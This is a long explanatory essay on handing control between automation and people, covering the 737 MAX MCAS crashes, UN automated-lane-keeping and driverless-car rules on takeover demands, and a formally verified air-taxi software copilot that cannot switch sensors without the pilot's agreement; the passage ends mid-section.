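The night before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started just after take-off and continued for the rest of the flight, about 96 minutes. The captain compared the instruments, worked out which side was wrong and gave control to the first officer. After 12 activations, and 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the trim trouble began, the crew used two cut-out switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor and trimmed by hand from then on.

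This crew had some advantages. An engineer had told the captain about the new sensor, and a third pilot in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft was diving. They still took 55 times as long as the four seconds in the guidance.

The next morning, the crew of Lion Air 610 had the same false reading. The recorder picked up no discussion of the earlier faults before departure. The captain pulled on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but used the trim switches only after the movement had run for ten seconds. After that, the captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming back after each activation, of which the NTSB counts more than 20 in about the last six minutes. Meanwhile, the first officer was searching for a checklist and a controller kept issuing new headings.

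The captain then handed over control without mentioning the constant trimming. The first officer made only short corrections, and the force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, and only for a short time with both hands. The crash killed all 189 people aboard.

Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add a warning to the flight manual. The warning described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off.

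Shortly after the Ethiopian Airlines flight took off on 10 March 2019, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right one. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain partly reversed this. He fully countered a second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then used the cut-out switches, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim they needed to correct the problem.

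They now had to hold the nose up by force or turn a trim wheel by hand. JATR points out that the wheel gets harder to turn with speed and with distance from the trimmed position. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that somebody had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people aboard died.

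### Crew, maintenance and design

The crews' performance affected the outcome. The Denpasar crew landed safely, and Lion Air 610 stayed under control until the captain handed over to the first officer. KNKT criticises the Lion Air 610 crew's communication and notes that the first officer's training records showed difficulty in handling the aircraft. The Denpasar captain reported that instruments disagreed, but not that the stick shaker had activated or that the crew had used the cut-out switches. Reporting either one might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

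Maintenance failed as well. A US repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated the sensor. The engineer who fitted it in Denpasar did not record the results of the installation test, and the photographs supplied as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft. When investigators tried the test on a deliberately misaligned sensor, the test detected the fault.

A software error made the fault harder to find. The MAX should have displayed a warning when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. About 20% of airlines had bought the indicator, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

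The investigators gave these causes different weight partly because their investigations had different purposes. KNKT examined everything that contributed to one crash. The NTSB's 2019 report examined why the certification process had expected pilots to respond differently, and stressed that it did not analyse the pilots' actions. Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB also disagreed about Ethiopian 302. Ethiopia's final report in December 2022 blamed an electrical fault for the bad sensor data, while the NTSB thought a bird had hit the sensor and that the report said too little about the crew.

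The design deserves most of the blame for the Lion Air crash, although better work by the crew or the engineers could have prevented it. Designers know in advance that sensors fail and crews vary. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely, so the assumption was a fault in the design.

### The redesign

In September 2019 the FAA's deputy administrator described the planned changes to Congress. As Air101 (2019) reported, MCAS would read both sensors, not operate if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had also limited MCAS so that pilots could always overcome it with the column.

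| Change | What it restored |
|---|---|
| Compares two sensors | The limit on when MCAS may act. A single false reading can no longer pass for an approaching stall |
| Acts once per event | The limit on total movement, which the cap on each activation had failed to provide |
| Can't overpower the column | The pilot's ability to override MCAS, which the hazard assessment had taken for granted |
| Sensor-disagreement warning on every aircraft | Information for pilots and engineers, not a limit on MCAS |
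| MCAS in manuals and simulator training | Some basis for expecting pilots to recognise a failure |

The first change would probably have prevented both accidents, because the sensors differed by about 21 degrees in one and 59 degrees in the other. It would not help if both sensors were wrong in the same way, such as by freezing at the same angle. The other two limits matter in that case. They also make the pilot's reaction time much less important, because a single activation that the column can overcome does not require a quick response.

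The comparison cannot show which sensor is right, so MCAS switches off when the sensors disagree. This is acceptable only if the aircraft is safe without MCAS. Boeing had rated the loss of MCAS as minor, but JATR wanted the FAA to check how the MAX behaves in a stall without MCAS and related functions.

### What changed in certification

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every warning that a failure could trigger, and to have makers of other US-certified airliners do the same. It also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The remaining recommendations were to set standards for systems that show pilots which of several warnings to deal with first, and then to require such systems.

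Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, the FAA must require whole-aircraft safety assessments of significant design changes, using realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must also disclose any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a crew command. These provisions would have required Boeing to explain MCAS to the FAA in full.

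In August 2024 the FAA published a new version of 25.1309, which took effect that September, with guidance to replace a 1988 circular that JATR had called "geriatric". The new rule states that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, but this helps only if engineers correctly identify which conditions are catastrophic. Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation as major rather than catastrophic, so an engineer who made the same assumptions about pilots today could still conclude that the single-failure rule did not apply.

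Engineers generally show compliance with 25.1309 by following two documents from the standards body SAE. ARP4754B covers aircraft and system development, and ARP4761A covers safety assessment, including the expected crew response to each failure. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory. Neogi and colleagues found that in 2025 the industry still lacked an agreed guide to validating expected crew responses.

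After the accidents, regulators asked SAE's safety and human-factors committees to work on the problem together. SAE's report on human considerations in hazard assessments, AIR7127, was still a draft when last reported. *WG-63 SG-2*, a page from SAE's European counterpart, EUROCAE, lists a document on the same subject, ER-041, as a draft due by 30 June 2026. It is unclear whether either has since been published. Both would be advisory and would not by themselves change the law.

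Other groups have produced methods in the meantime. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, grew out of a review of the MAX recommendations and describes how to predict crew errors. ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* reproduces a certification memorandum for large aeroplanes, which sets out a structured way to validate expected crew behaviour, including how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure. SAE's report AIR6913 supplements the usual safety assessment with a different kind of hazard analysis, STPA. A talk about the report, *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment* (2025), lists human factors among the subjects where the analysis can help.

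Where past experience is no guide to how pilots will react, Neogi and colleagues suggest testing them in a simulator. For MCAS, a fair test would have used ordinary airline crews, started with a false sensor reading, and included the shaking control column, the conflicting instruments and an air traffic controller asking for new headings. It would also have let MCAS activate more than once. Even then, pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they are likely to react faster than a crew on a routine flight.

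## Automated lane keeping: handing the car back to the driver

Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), a car driving itself on a motorway must normally give its driver at least ten seconds to respond when it needs them to take over, and must stop by itself if they don't. Boeing was less cautious with the 737 MAX. It assumed that pilots would notice and counter a runaway stabiliser within about four seconds, and the aircraft had no backup when they took longer.

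The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without input from the driver. A manufacturer submits a car to a testing organisation, called a technical service, and a national authority approves the model. Other countries that apply the regulation then recognise the approval.

### Assisted and automated driving

Regulation 157 sets the outer limits of an automated lane keeping system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. The system may drive only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, and no faster than 130 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers then set narrower limits. They must declare a top speed based on how far ahead the sensors can see, and the system must slow down for bad weather or tight curves. The Alliance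 for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group, argues that manufacturers already have a good reason to define the domain precisely, because they must test more conditions if they define it loosely.

Many cars that steer themselves only assist the driver. UN Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that can steer and control speed continuously, but the driver stays responsible for controlling the car throughout. Only an automated system may let the driver disengage from driving, because only it can manage every situation that designers can reasonably expect within its domain.

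The fallback user is the person who must be ready to take over an automated car. This person may look away from the road until the car requests a takeover. On a quiet motorway, assisted and automated driving can feel the same, so a driver can easily start treating an assisted car as an automated one.

A crash in China shows how little time a supervising driver may get to take over. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour on an expressway in Anhui province with its assisted-driving function on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 kilometres an hour, two to four seconds after the warning, and three people died.

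The car covered roughly 60 to 120 metres between the warning and the crash. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, it would have needed 65 metres to stop from its original speed, plus 32 metres for each second the driver took to react. A driver who was already watching the road might have seen the roadworks before the warning, and the design relied on that. The car had warned the driver about having hands off the wheel nearly eight minutes earlier, but this doesn't show where the driver was looking just before the crash.

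Regulation 157 would have required the car itself to deal with the barrier, because an automated lane keeping system must be able to stop for a blocked lane at any operating speed.

### Before the driver may look away

The system is off whenever the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. Even then, it may activate only if all of these conditions hold:

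- the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened
- the driver is available to take over
- no failure affects the system's safety or operation
- the data recorder is working
- the weather and the road allow the system to operate
- the system has passed its own self-check
- the car is on the right kind of road.

If any condition stops being true, the system must normally issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over.

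The original regulation limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour, which made them useful mainly in traffic jams. The version in force since January 2023 raises the limit to 130, but a car may exceed 60 only if it can change lanes while bringing itself to a stop. Without that ability, it might have to stop in the fast lane of a motorway.

The hardest condition to check is whether the driver is available. The system must have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control that only the driver operates. With fewer than two, it must warn the driver immediately, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

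Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the system has confirmed both signs. If the system takes all the time the rules allow for its checks, it may need 30 seconds to detect this and 15 more to issue the demand. It must then normally wait at least another 10 seconds before it starts to stop the car. In those 55 seconds the car would travel about 2 kilometres at its top speed. A camera that recognises closed eyes could shorten the delay considerably. The delay is tolerable because the system is still driving, whereas in an assisted car with the driver asleep, nobody would be watching the road.

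### The transition demand

The system must recognise every situation in which it has to hand control back to the driver. Some are predictable, such as the motorway exit on a planned route. Others, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, arise during the journey, and the system must issue the takeover demand as soon as it detects them. It must do the same if it detects a failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation.

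The demand starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must become stronger and include a signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. Any film the driver is watching on the car's own screen must stop as soon as the demand begins. Meanwhile the system keeps driving. It may slow down but may not stop without a reason, such as an obstacle in the road.

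If the driver does not respond, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a standstill. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before beginning the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may begin immediately. This clause sets no maximum wait. During the manoeuvre, the system should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

The table shows how far a car travels if it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate.

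| Stage | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 seconds, by when the warning must become stronger | 67 m | 144 m |
| Full 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total from demand to standstill (calculated before rounding) | 201 m | 524 m |

For a predictable event, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver does not respond. A car approaching its exit at 130 kilometres an hour would therefore have to alert the driver at least 524 metres beforehand, or 687 metres if it were designed to brake at 2 metres per second squared.

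Sudden hazards leave much less time. A car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour needs 130 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the limit above which the regulation treats braking as an emergency manoeuvre. If the sensors first detect a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, the car would reach it in about four seconds at constant speed, long before the ten seconds were up. The system must brake by itself, and may use the car's full braking power if necessary. The ten seconds give the driver time to take over while the car is still driving safely, but they do not protect the car against a hazard it has only just detected.

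### Taking back control

A driver can switch the system off at any time with a dedicated control or by steering firmly enough to override it. A driver who is holding the wheel can also switch it off by braking or accelerating. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off if it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead.

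If the driver brakes harder than the system but is not holding the wheel, the car slows down as the driver wishes. The system stays on and issues a transition demand, because switching off would leave nobody steering.

The regulation also lets the system weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. For example, a driver who wakes suddenly and steers sharply towards another car might feel the wheel resist. Because the car may briefly override the driver, its sensors have to be right about the danger. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, by contrast, lets the pilot interrupt a recovery.

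When the system switches off, it must not automatically hand over to an assistance function that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This rule guards against mode confusion. If the car still held its lane after the handover, a driver might reasonably believe the automated system was still on, much as the MD-88's captain believed the autopilot would stop at 5,000 feet. The car may gradually reduce its steering assistance while the driver gets used to steering again, and emergency braking must remain available.

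### Stopping without the driver

The minimal risk manoeuvre is the car's equivalent of the F-16's recovery controller. If the driver stays unresponsive, the car has to stop on a road where other traffic may be travelling at 130 kilometres an hour.

The system must choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances. If the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, that place might be the hard shoulder. Otherwise the car stops in its own lane, following a suitable path if the lane markings are missing. The hazard lights come on at the start, and the car normally waits at least three seconds before starting to change lanes. It may brake harder than 4 metres per second squared for a very short time, for instance to jolt the driver into responding.

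The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver must restart the car before using the system again, so someone who sleeps through a demand to take over cannot reactivate it just by pressing a button.

### What testers drive and what auditors read

Regulation 157 combines track and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety work. The audit matters most for conditions that the tests do not cover.

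| Method | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Test track | Situations that testers can stage, such as keeping the lane, stopping for an obstacle and responding to a car that cuts in |
| Public road | Behaviour in ordinary traffic |
| Audit of documents | Which situations trigger a transition demand, how the system judges whether a driver is available and attentive, how hard a driver must steer to override it, and which failures lead to an immediate stop |

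Some of the driving requirements are very exact. When a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if:

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for a short delay. If the automated car is closing at 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule applies only if the other car keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A collision would mean the automated car had failed if the gap was 12 metres, but might not if it was 11 metres. Even at 11 metres, the system must try to reduce the danger and must not switch itself off.

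There is no such formula for the driver's part of the handover. A tester can check whether the car waits ten seconds, but that doesn't show how many drivers could take over safely in that time.

### How long drivers take

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover time, which is roughly the time between a request and the driver's first action. The average takeover times they collected had a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of about 1.5, and ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Individual drivers varied more, because each of these times is an average for a group.

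Drivers were slower to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something that required looking away from the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent and when the request included sound or vibration, which supports Regulation 157's requirement that a transition demand include one or the other from the start. They were also faster if they had already taken over once during the experiment. On real roads, drivers might go weeks without a transition demand, so they may be slower there than in the experiments.

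Some drivers take a very long time to resume control when there is no emergency. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers switched back to manual control when they felt ready. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds without another task, with a median of about 4.6, and between about 3 and 21 seconds while reading, with a median of about 6.1. Some of the slowest drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, and a louder warning after four seconds would probably have sped them up. Even so, an average of a few seconds is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the drivers for whom the car may have to stop itself.

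A driver who takes the wheel quickly may still drive badly. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after automation switched off. In a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, drivers warned five seconds before an obstacle decided what to do faster than those warned seven seconds before, but generally handled the situation worse. Takeover time alone is therefore a poor measure of safety, because time pressure can make drivers respond faster but less well.

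A later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) pooled 51 experiments and examined both the speed and quality of takeovers. Doing other tasks made takeovers worse, particularly if the tasks used the same abilities as driving, such as looking and using the hands. There was only weak evidence that shorter warnings made takeovers worse, and giving drivers extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference. The existing studies therefore don't establish how many seconds of warning drivers need.

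### Whether ten seconds is justified

Ten seconds is nearly four times the average that Zhang and colleagues report, so most drivers should at least have started to respond by then. But it is well short of the slowest times in Eriksson and Stanton's study, and of the time drivers took to steady their steering, so a ten-second limit is weak proof that a driver is ready.

Ten seconds is easier to defend as the minimum time a car must wait before it stops itself. If a driver doesn't respond within that time, the car brakes and turns on its hazard lights, whereas an aircraft could become uncontrollable if its pilot missed Boeing's four seconds. The risk from a driver's slow response then depends mostly on how dangerous it is to stop on that stretch of road.

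Even if few drivers respond slowly, a large fleet could still make many unplanned stops. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet makes 100,000 handovers a day and 1% of drivers take longer than ten seconds. If every car begins to stop after ten seconds, the earliest the rules allow, the fleet would begin 1,000 unplanned stops a day. Manufacturers therefore need to know how long the slowest 1% of drivers take, which a study with 26 participants can hardly measure. Waiting 20 seconds would reduce the number of stops, but the cars would drive themselves for longer when they might be about to leave the conditions they were designed for.

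A fixed minimum is easy to check with a stopwatch, and a manufacturer can't shorten it by claiming that its own customers need only three seconds. But it guarantees the same amount of time to a driver who is glancing at a map and one who has just woken up. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring the system to check that the driver is available throughout the journey and attentive at the handover. However, a driver whose eyes have just returned to the road can pass the attentiveness check without yet knowing what is in the next lane.

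A fixed time is therefore best used as a minimum, combined with a check that the driver is actually driving before the system disengages. In 2026, several countries proposed a similar approach in amendments to a newer regulation that has no ten-second rule.

### Regulation 185 and the safety case

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in general, including cars with no driver. One is UN Regulation 185, which works through official approval, like Regulation 157. The other is Global Technical Regulation 26. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, it contains the same technical requirements but also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

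Neither regulation applies automatically everywhere. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in roughly a month. But according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), Regulation 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027, because countries have six months from 30 July to object. It will fail if more than a fifth of them do. For the global regulation, *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains that each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and gives written notice if it finds that it cannot.

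The new rules also take a different approach to evidence. In March 2026, a co-chair of the group that wrote them said the drafts depended less on strict tests with pass marks than on safety management, safety cases and monitoring of cars in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety management system is the manufacturer's organised process for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell.

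A safety case for a motorway handover might begin with the claim that the car can return control to its driver without unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would then break this into smaller claims and support each one:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The system notices early enough that it is about to leave its domain | Sensor tests in rain, in fog and at roadworks |
| It can tell whether the fallback user is available | Error rates of the driver camera for many kinds of people |
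| The user notices the request | Trials with ordinary drivers who are reading or watching films |
| The user drives safely afterwards | Steering, braking and near misses in the first minute |
| The car stops acceptably if the user fails to respond | Track tests, and a study of where such stops would happen |

A safety argument can reveal an assumption that a fixed test leaves out. A manufacturer would have to state how quickly it expects people to respond and explain why, which Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX did not do convincingly. But one weak claim can undermine the whole argument, and an auditor who shares the manufacturer's assumptions may accept them too easily.

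The industry's main complaint is that the standard is vague. It requires an automated system to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft text doesn't define this driver, or specify how a manufacturer could demonstrate equivalence or how much validation is enough. It also objects that a flat ban on causing collisions doesn't account for blocked sensors, stopping distances and other people's behaviour. The group still supported adopting the rules.

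Car makers have a commercial interest in lighter requirements, but the criticism of the standard is fair. Two auditors could look at the same handover data and disagree about whether a careful driver would have done better. Regulation 157 has a similar standard for conditions it does not specify, but backs it up with figures such as the cut-in formula. However, a car that met every figure could still be unsafe in a situation nobody wrote a test for, and a driverless taxi in a city will encounter far more of these situations than a car on a motorway.

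The United Kingdom found a more basic problem in Regulation 185, where some requirements have no specific method of assessment and some assessments have no matching requirement. It listed these in a September 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Without a specific method, auditors have no clear instructions for checking whether a manufacturer has met a requirement.

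Monitoring cars in use could eventually supply some of the missing evidence. The European Commission tested possible indicators of crash risk on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by distance to the vehicle in front, a randomly chosen crash would look riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with about 83% when judged by time to collision. Regulators could monitor handovers similarly by counting unanswered requests and near misses soon after a takeover. They would learn about drivers who are slow to take over and whom no simulator study had recruited, but those drivers would already be on public roads when the evidence arrived.

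In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, sensibly calls the rules the start of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

### What happens when the fallback user does not respond

According to AUTOCRYPT, the new rules require a car to reach a mitigated risk condition if its fallback user is missing or fails to respond. This resembles Regulation 157's minimal risk manoeuvre, but manufacturers have more freedom in how to carry it out. According to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the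 motorway or in the nearest parking space.

A May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), put a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared alongside the fallback in an annex to the global text. The same figure appears in the older regulation.

China's counterpart is the national standard GB 44721:2026. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the country's corresponding rules were based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. An unanswered request therefore probably leads to the same basic result in China, but the added provisions could set different times or stopping places.

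| Rule | When the fallback user does not respond |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | The car begins to stop no earlier than 10 seconds after the request, or at once after a severe failure. It aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s² |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | The car moves to a mitigated risk condition. The manufacturer justifies the method and the stopping place |
| GB 44721:2026 | Probably the same basic duty as the global text, on which China says it based its rules, with more detail |

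In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed a series of corrections to the newer text. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises these corrections. The proposers pointed out that the text did not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They also wanted three measures, versions of which are already in Regulation 157: a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stronger warnings if the user is slow to respond, and an end to films and games as soon as the handover starts.

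Other proposals go further than the older regulation. The system would reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and could increase it again if the car became unsafe. It would have to detect an appropriate response from the user before treating them as engaged. If the user was still not engaged when the available time ran out, the system would cancel the handover, tell the user why, and normally bring the car to a mitigated risk condition. The proposals don't specify the available time in seconds, but they would do more than a time limit alone can to protect a driver who puts a hand on the wheel after three seconds and needs another thirty to steer steadily.

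### Moving from automated to assisted driving

The newer rules may not keep Regulation 157's ban on switching automatically to assisted driving. In December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed allowing an automated system to fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The UN group listed such transitions for future work in May 2026, and they were still on its list in September.

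A good reason to allow them is that a driver who takes over after an hour of reading may steer badly at first, and help staying in the lane could prevent a crash while the driver settles in. This help might also avoid some stops in live traffic.

The car would feel the same before and after the change, but the driver, who had been free to look away, would now be responsible for every moment of driving. A driver who missed the change could end up like the driver of the Xiaomi, with a few seconds' warning of a barrier and no system designed to stop for it without the driver's help. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring the driver to confirm the change while looking at the road, by using clearly different displays, or by ending the assistance after a minute or so. Each measure would need trials with ordinary drivers. The UN group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

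## A software copilot for air taxis: proving that the pilot keeps the final decision

Under Regulation 157, a car stops by itself if its driver never answers a request to take over. An experimental software copilot for air taxis had less authority. It could warn the pilot that a position sensor was wrong, but it had to keep using that sensor until the pilot agreed to a change. Its designers set out to prove mathematically that it would respect this limit.

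The copilot came out of a NASA-funded project called Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (AHMIIAS). According to Neogi and colleagues, it ran from February 2021 to March 2023. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, led the work with the Florida Institute of Technology and the company Soar Technology.

### One pilot and one program

Air taxis would carry passengers short distances, often above a city, with one pilot or none. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) describe a software copilot for an aircraft with one pilot. They tested it in the X-Plane flight simulator on a model of the AW609, a tiltrotor that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane.

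In the first of two scenarios, tall buildings disturb the aircraft's GPS. The copilot compares the GPS position with those from a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's movements. It finds that the GPS position doesn't match the other two, works out the position without GPS and alerts the pilot, who accepts or rejects the diagnosis.

In the second scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing. The copilot calculates routes to other sites and presents the best one with its reasons. The pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives. The pilot makes the decision in both scenarios, although in the first the copilot detects the problem before the pilot does.

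The team took this division of work from crew resource management, which trains airline crews to work together. Two of its rules are that a crew member who reports something waits for an acknowledgement, and that the pilot in command listens to everyone and then decides. The team derived requirements for the copilot from these rules. The one followed here is that the active sensor must not change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable.

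### Contracts for a copilot and a pilot

The team checked the limit on a design before considering any code. They described the aircraft's components and connections in AADL, a standard language for modelling embedded systems, and used an add-on called AGREE to give the components contracts.

An assume-guarantee contract consists of assumptions and guarantees. Loonwerks' web page for its tool, *Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE)*, describes assumptions as what a component requires of its environment. Guarantees are what the component must do when those assumptions hold. A radio's contract might assume a supply of 22 to 30 volts and guarantee a clear signal. If the battery's contract guarantees 24 to 28 volts, an engineer can conclude that the radio will work without knowing how either device is built.

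AGREE applies the same reasoning to a whole system. It tries to prove a property of the system from the guarantees of its components, without analyzing their internals. This greatly reduces the search. Ten components with 1,000 internal states each could have up to 10³⁰ combined states, too many for a model checker to visit one by one, but their contracts may mention only a few variables.

The unusual step was to write a contract for the pilot as well. In simplified form, it reads:

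copilot reported the sensor unreliable one step ago ⇔ pilot now answers "agree" or "disagree"

The double arrow means that each side holds exactly when the other does, so the pilot answers every alert at the model's next step and never answers without an alert. The formula measures time in these steps rather than in seconds.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose requirements on a person the way they can on software, so they treat the pilot's guarantees as expectations, which researchers can test with people in a simulator. The cockpit display can enforce some of these expectations, for example by greying out the button for aborting a landing when the aircraft isn't landing.

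### The nine team properties

From these contracts, the team proved nine properties of the pilot and copilot together.

| | Property | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pilot responds to unreliable-sensor alerts | Restates the pilot's contract |
| 2, 3, 4 | It never happens that only sensor 1, only sensor 2 or only sensor 3 is reliable | Checks the comparison between sensors |
| 5 | Unless the active sensor becomes unreliable, the copilot recommends keeping it | Prevents needless changes |
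| 6 | If the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable and the copilot has recommended another, the recommended one becomes active | Puts the pilot's "yes" into effect |
| 7 | If the pilot disagrees, the active sensor does not change | Puts the pilot's "no" into effect |
| 8 | If an unreliable sensor is active, then the pilot disagreed, or it has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier | Limits how long a bad sensor stays in use |
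| 9 | The active sensor is one of those on board | Rules out a meaningless choice |

Properties 2 to 4 follow from how the copilot classifies sensors. It counts a sensor as reliable if the sensor's reported position is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. If the GPS and lidar positions are close enough, both sensors count as reliable, so there is never exactly one reliable sensor.

This test has weaknesses that the proofs don't remove. If two sensors are wrong in the same way, the copilot will accept both and reject the third, which is right. Two sensors can also pass while differing by more than the permitted amount, if the third reading is close enough to both. For example, if the permitted difference is 50 metres and the sensors place the aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 metres along a street, all three count as reliable, although the outer two are 80 metres apart.

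Property 7 is the limit on the copilot's authority. In simplified logic:

pilot disagrees → active sensor now = active sensor one step ago

AGREE can prove it from one line of the copilot's contract, which sets the active sensor at every step:

- if the copilot had not recommended a sensor, keep the current one
- otherwise, if the pilot agrees that the current sensor is unreliable, change to the recommended one
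- otherwise, keep the current one.

Suppose the pilot disagrees. If the copilot recommended no sensor, the first line keeps the current one. If it did recommend a sensor, the second line doesn't apply because the pilot hasn't agreed, so the third line keeps the current one. These are the only two cases, so the property holds at every step.

The argument doesn't rely on the pilot's contract. A pilot who says nothing also leaves the sensor unchanged, so the copilot can't exceed this limit just because the pilot is busy or unconscious. Property 8 does depend on the pilot answering, because only a "yes" can remove a bad sensor. Even with an attentive pilot, Property 8 allows a bad sensor to stay active for as long as the pilot wrongly disagrees.

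### From the contract to the copilot's rules

The AGREE proof shows that the team will behave properly if the copilot satisfies its contract. The designers then had to show that the actual program satisfied that contract.

They wrote the copilot in Soar, a system for building software agents out of if-then rules. At each cycle, the agent works out which actions its rules propose, selects one and carries it out. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the take-off rule as an example. In plain words, if the task is take-off, the aircraft is in vertical flight mode and the throttle is below 0.9, the rule proposes the take-off action. A paraphrase of the sensor rule in the same style would be:

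IF a sensor's error is over the limit AND the pilot's decision is "agree"
THEN choose a new sensor to use

A model checker can't read Soar directly, so the team built a translator that converts the rules into the language of a checker called nuXmv. The translator makes a list of all the variables, works out what kind of value each can hold, and turns every rule into a possible transition between states. The take-off rule becomes:

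next action =
take-off, if the agent is running, the task is take-off, the mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9
otherwise, the same action as before

The last line specifies what happens when a rule doesn't apply, which a model checker requires. The translator also has to select between rules that apply at the same moment. It handles only two levels of priority, placing rules with a priority at the top of the list and the others at the bottom.

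An automatic translator avoids the mistakes of copying by hand, and designers can rerun it whenever they change a rule. But nuXmv checks the translation rather than the original program, so an error in the translator can make the result wrong for that program.

### What the code check proved

The team mapped the copilot's contract to this property of the translated rules:

(sensor to use = none) UNTIL (pilot's decision = "agree" AND a sensor's error is over the limit)

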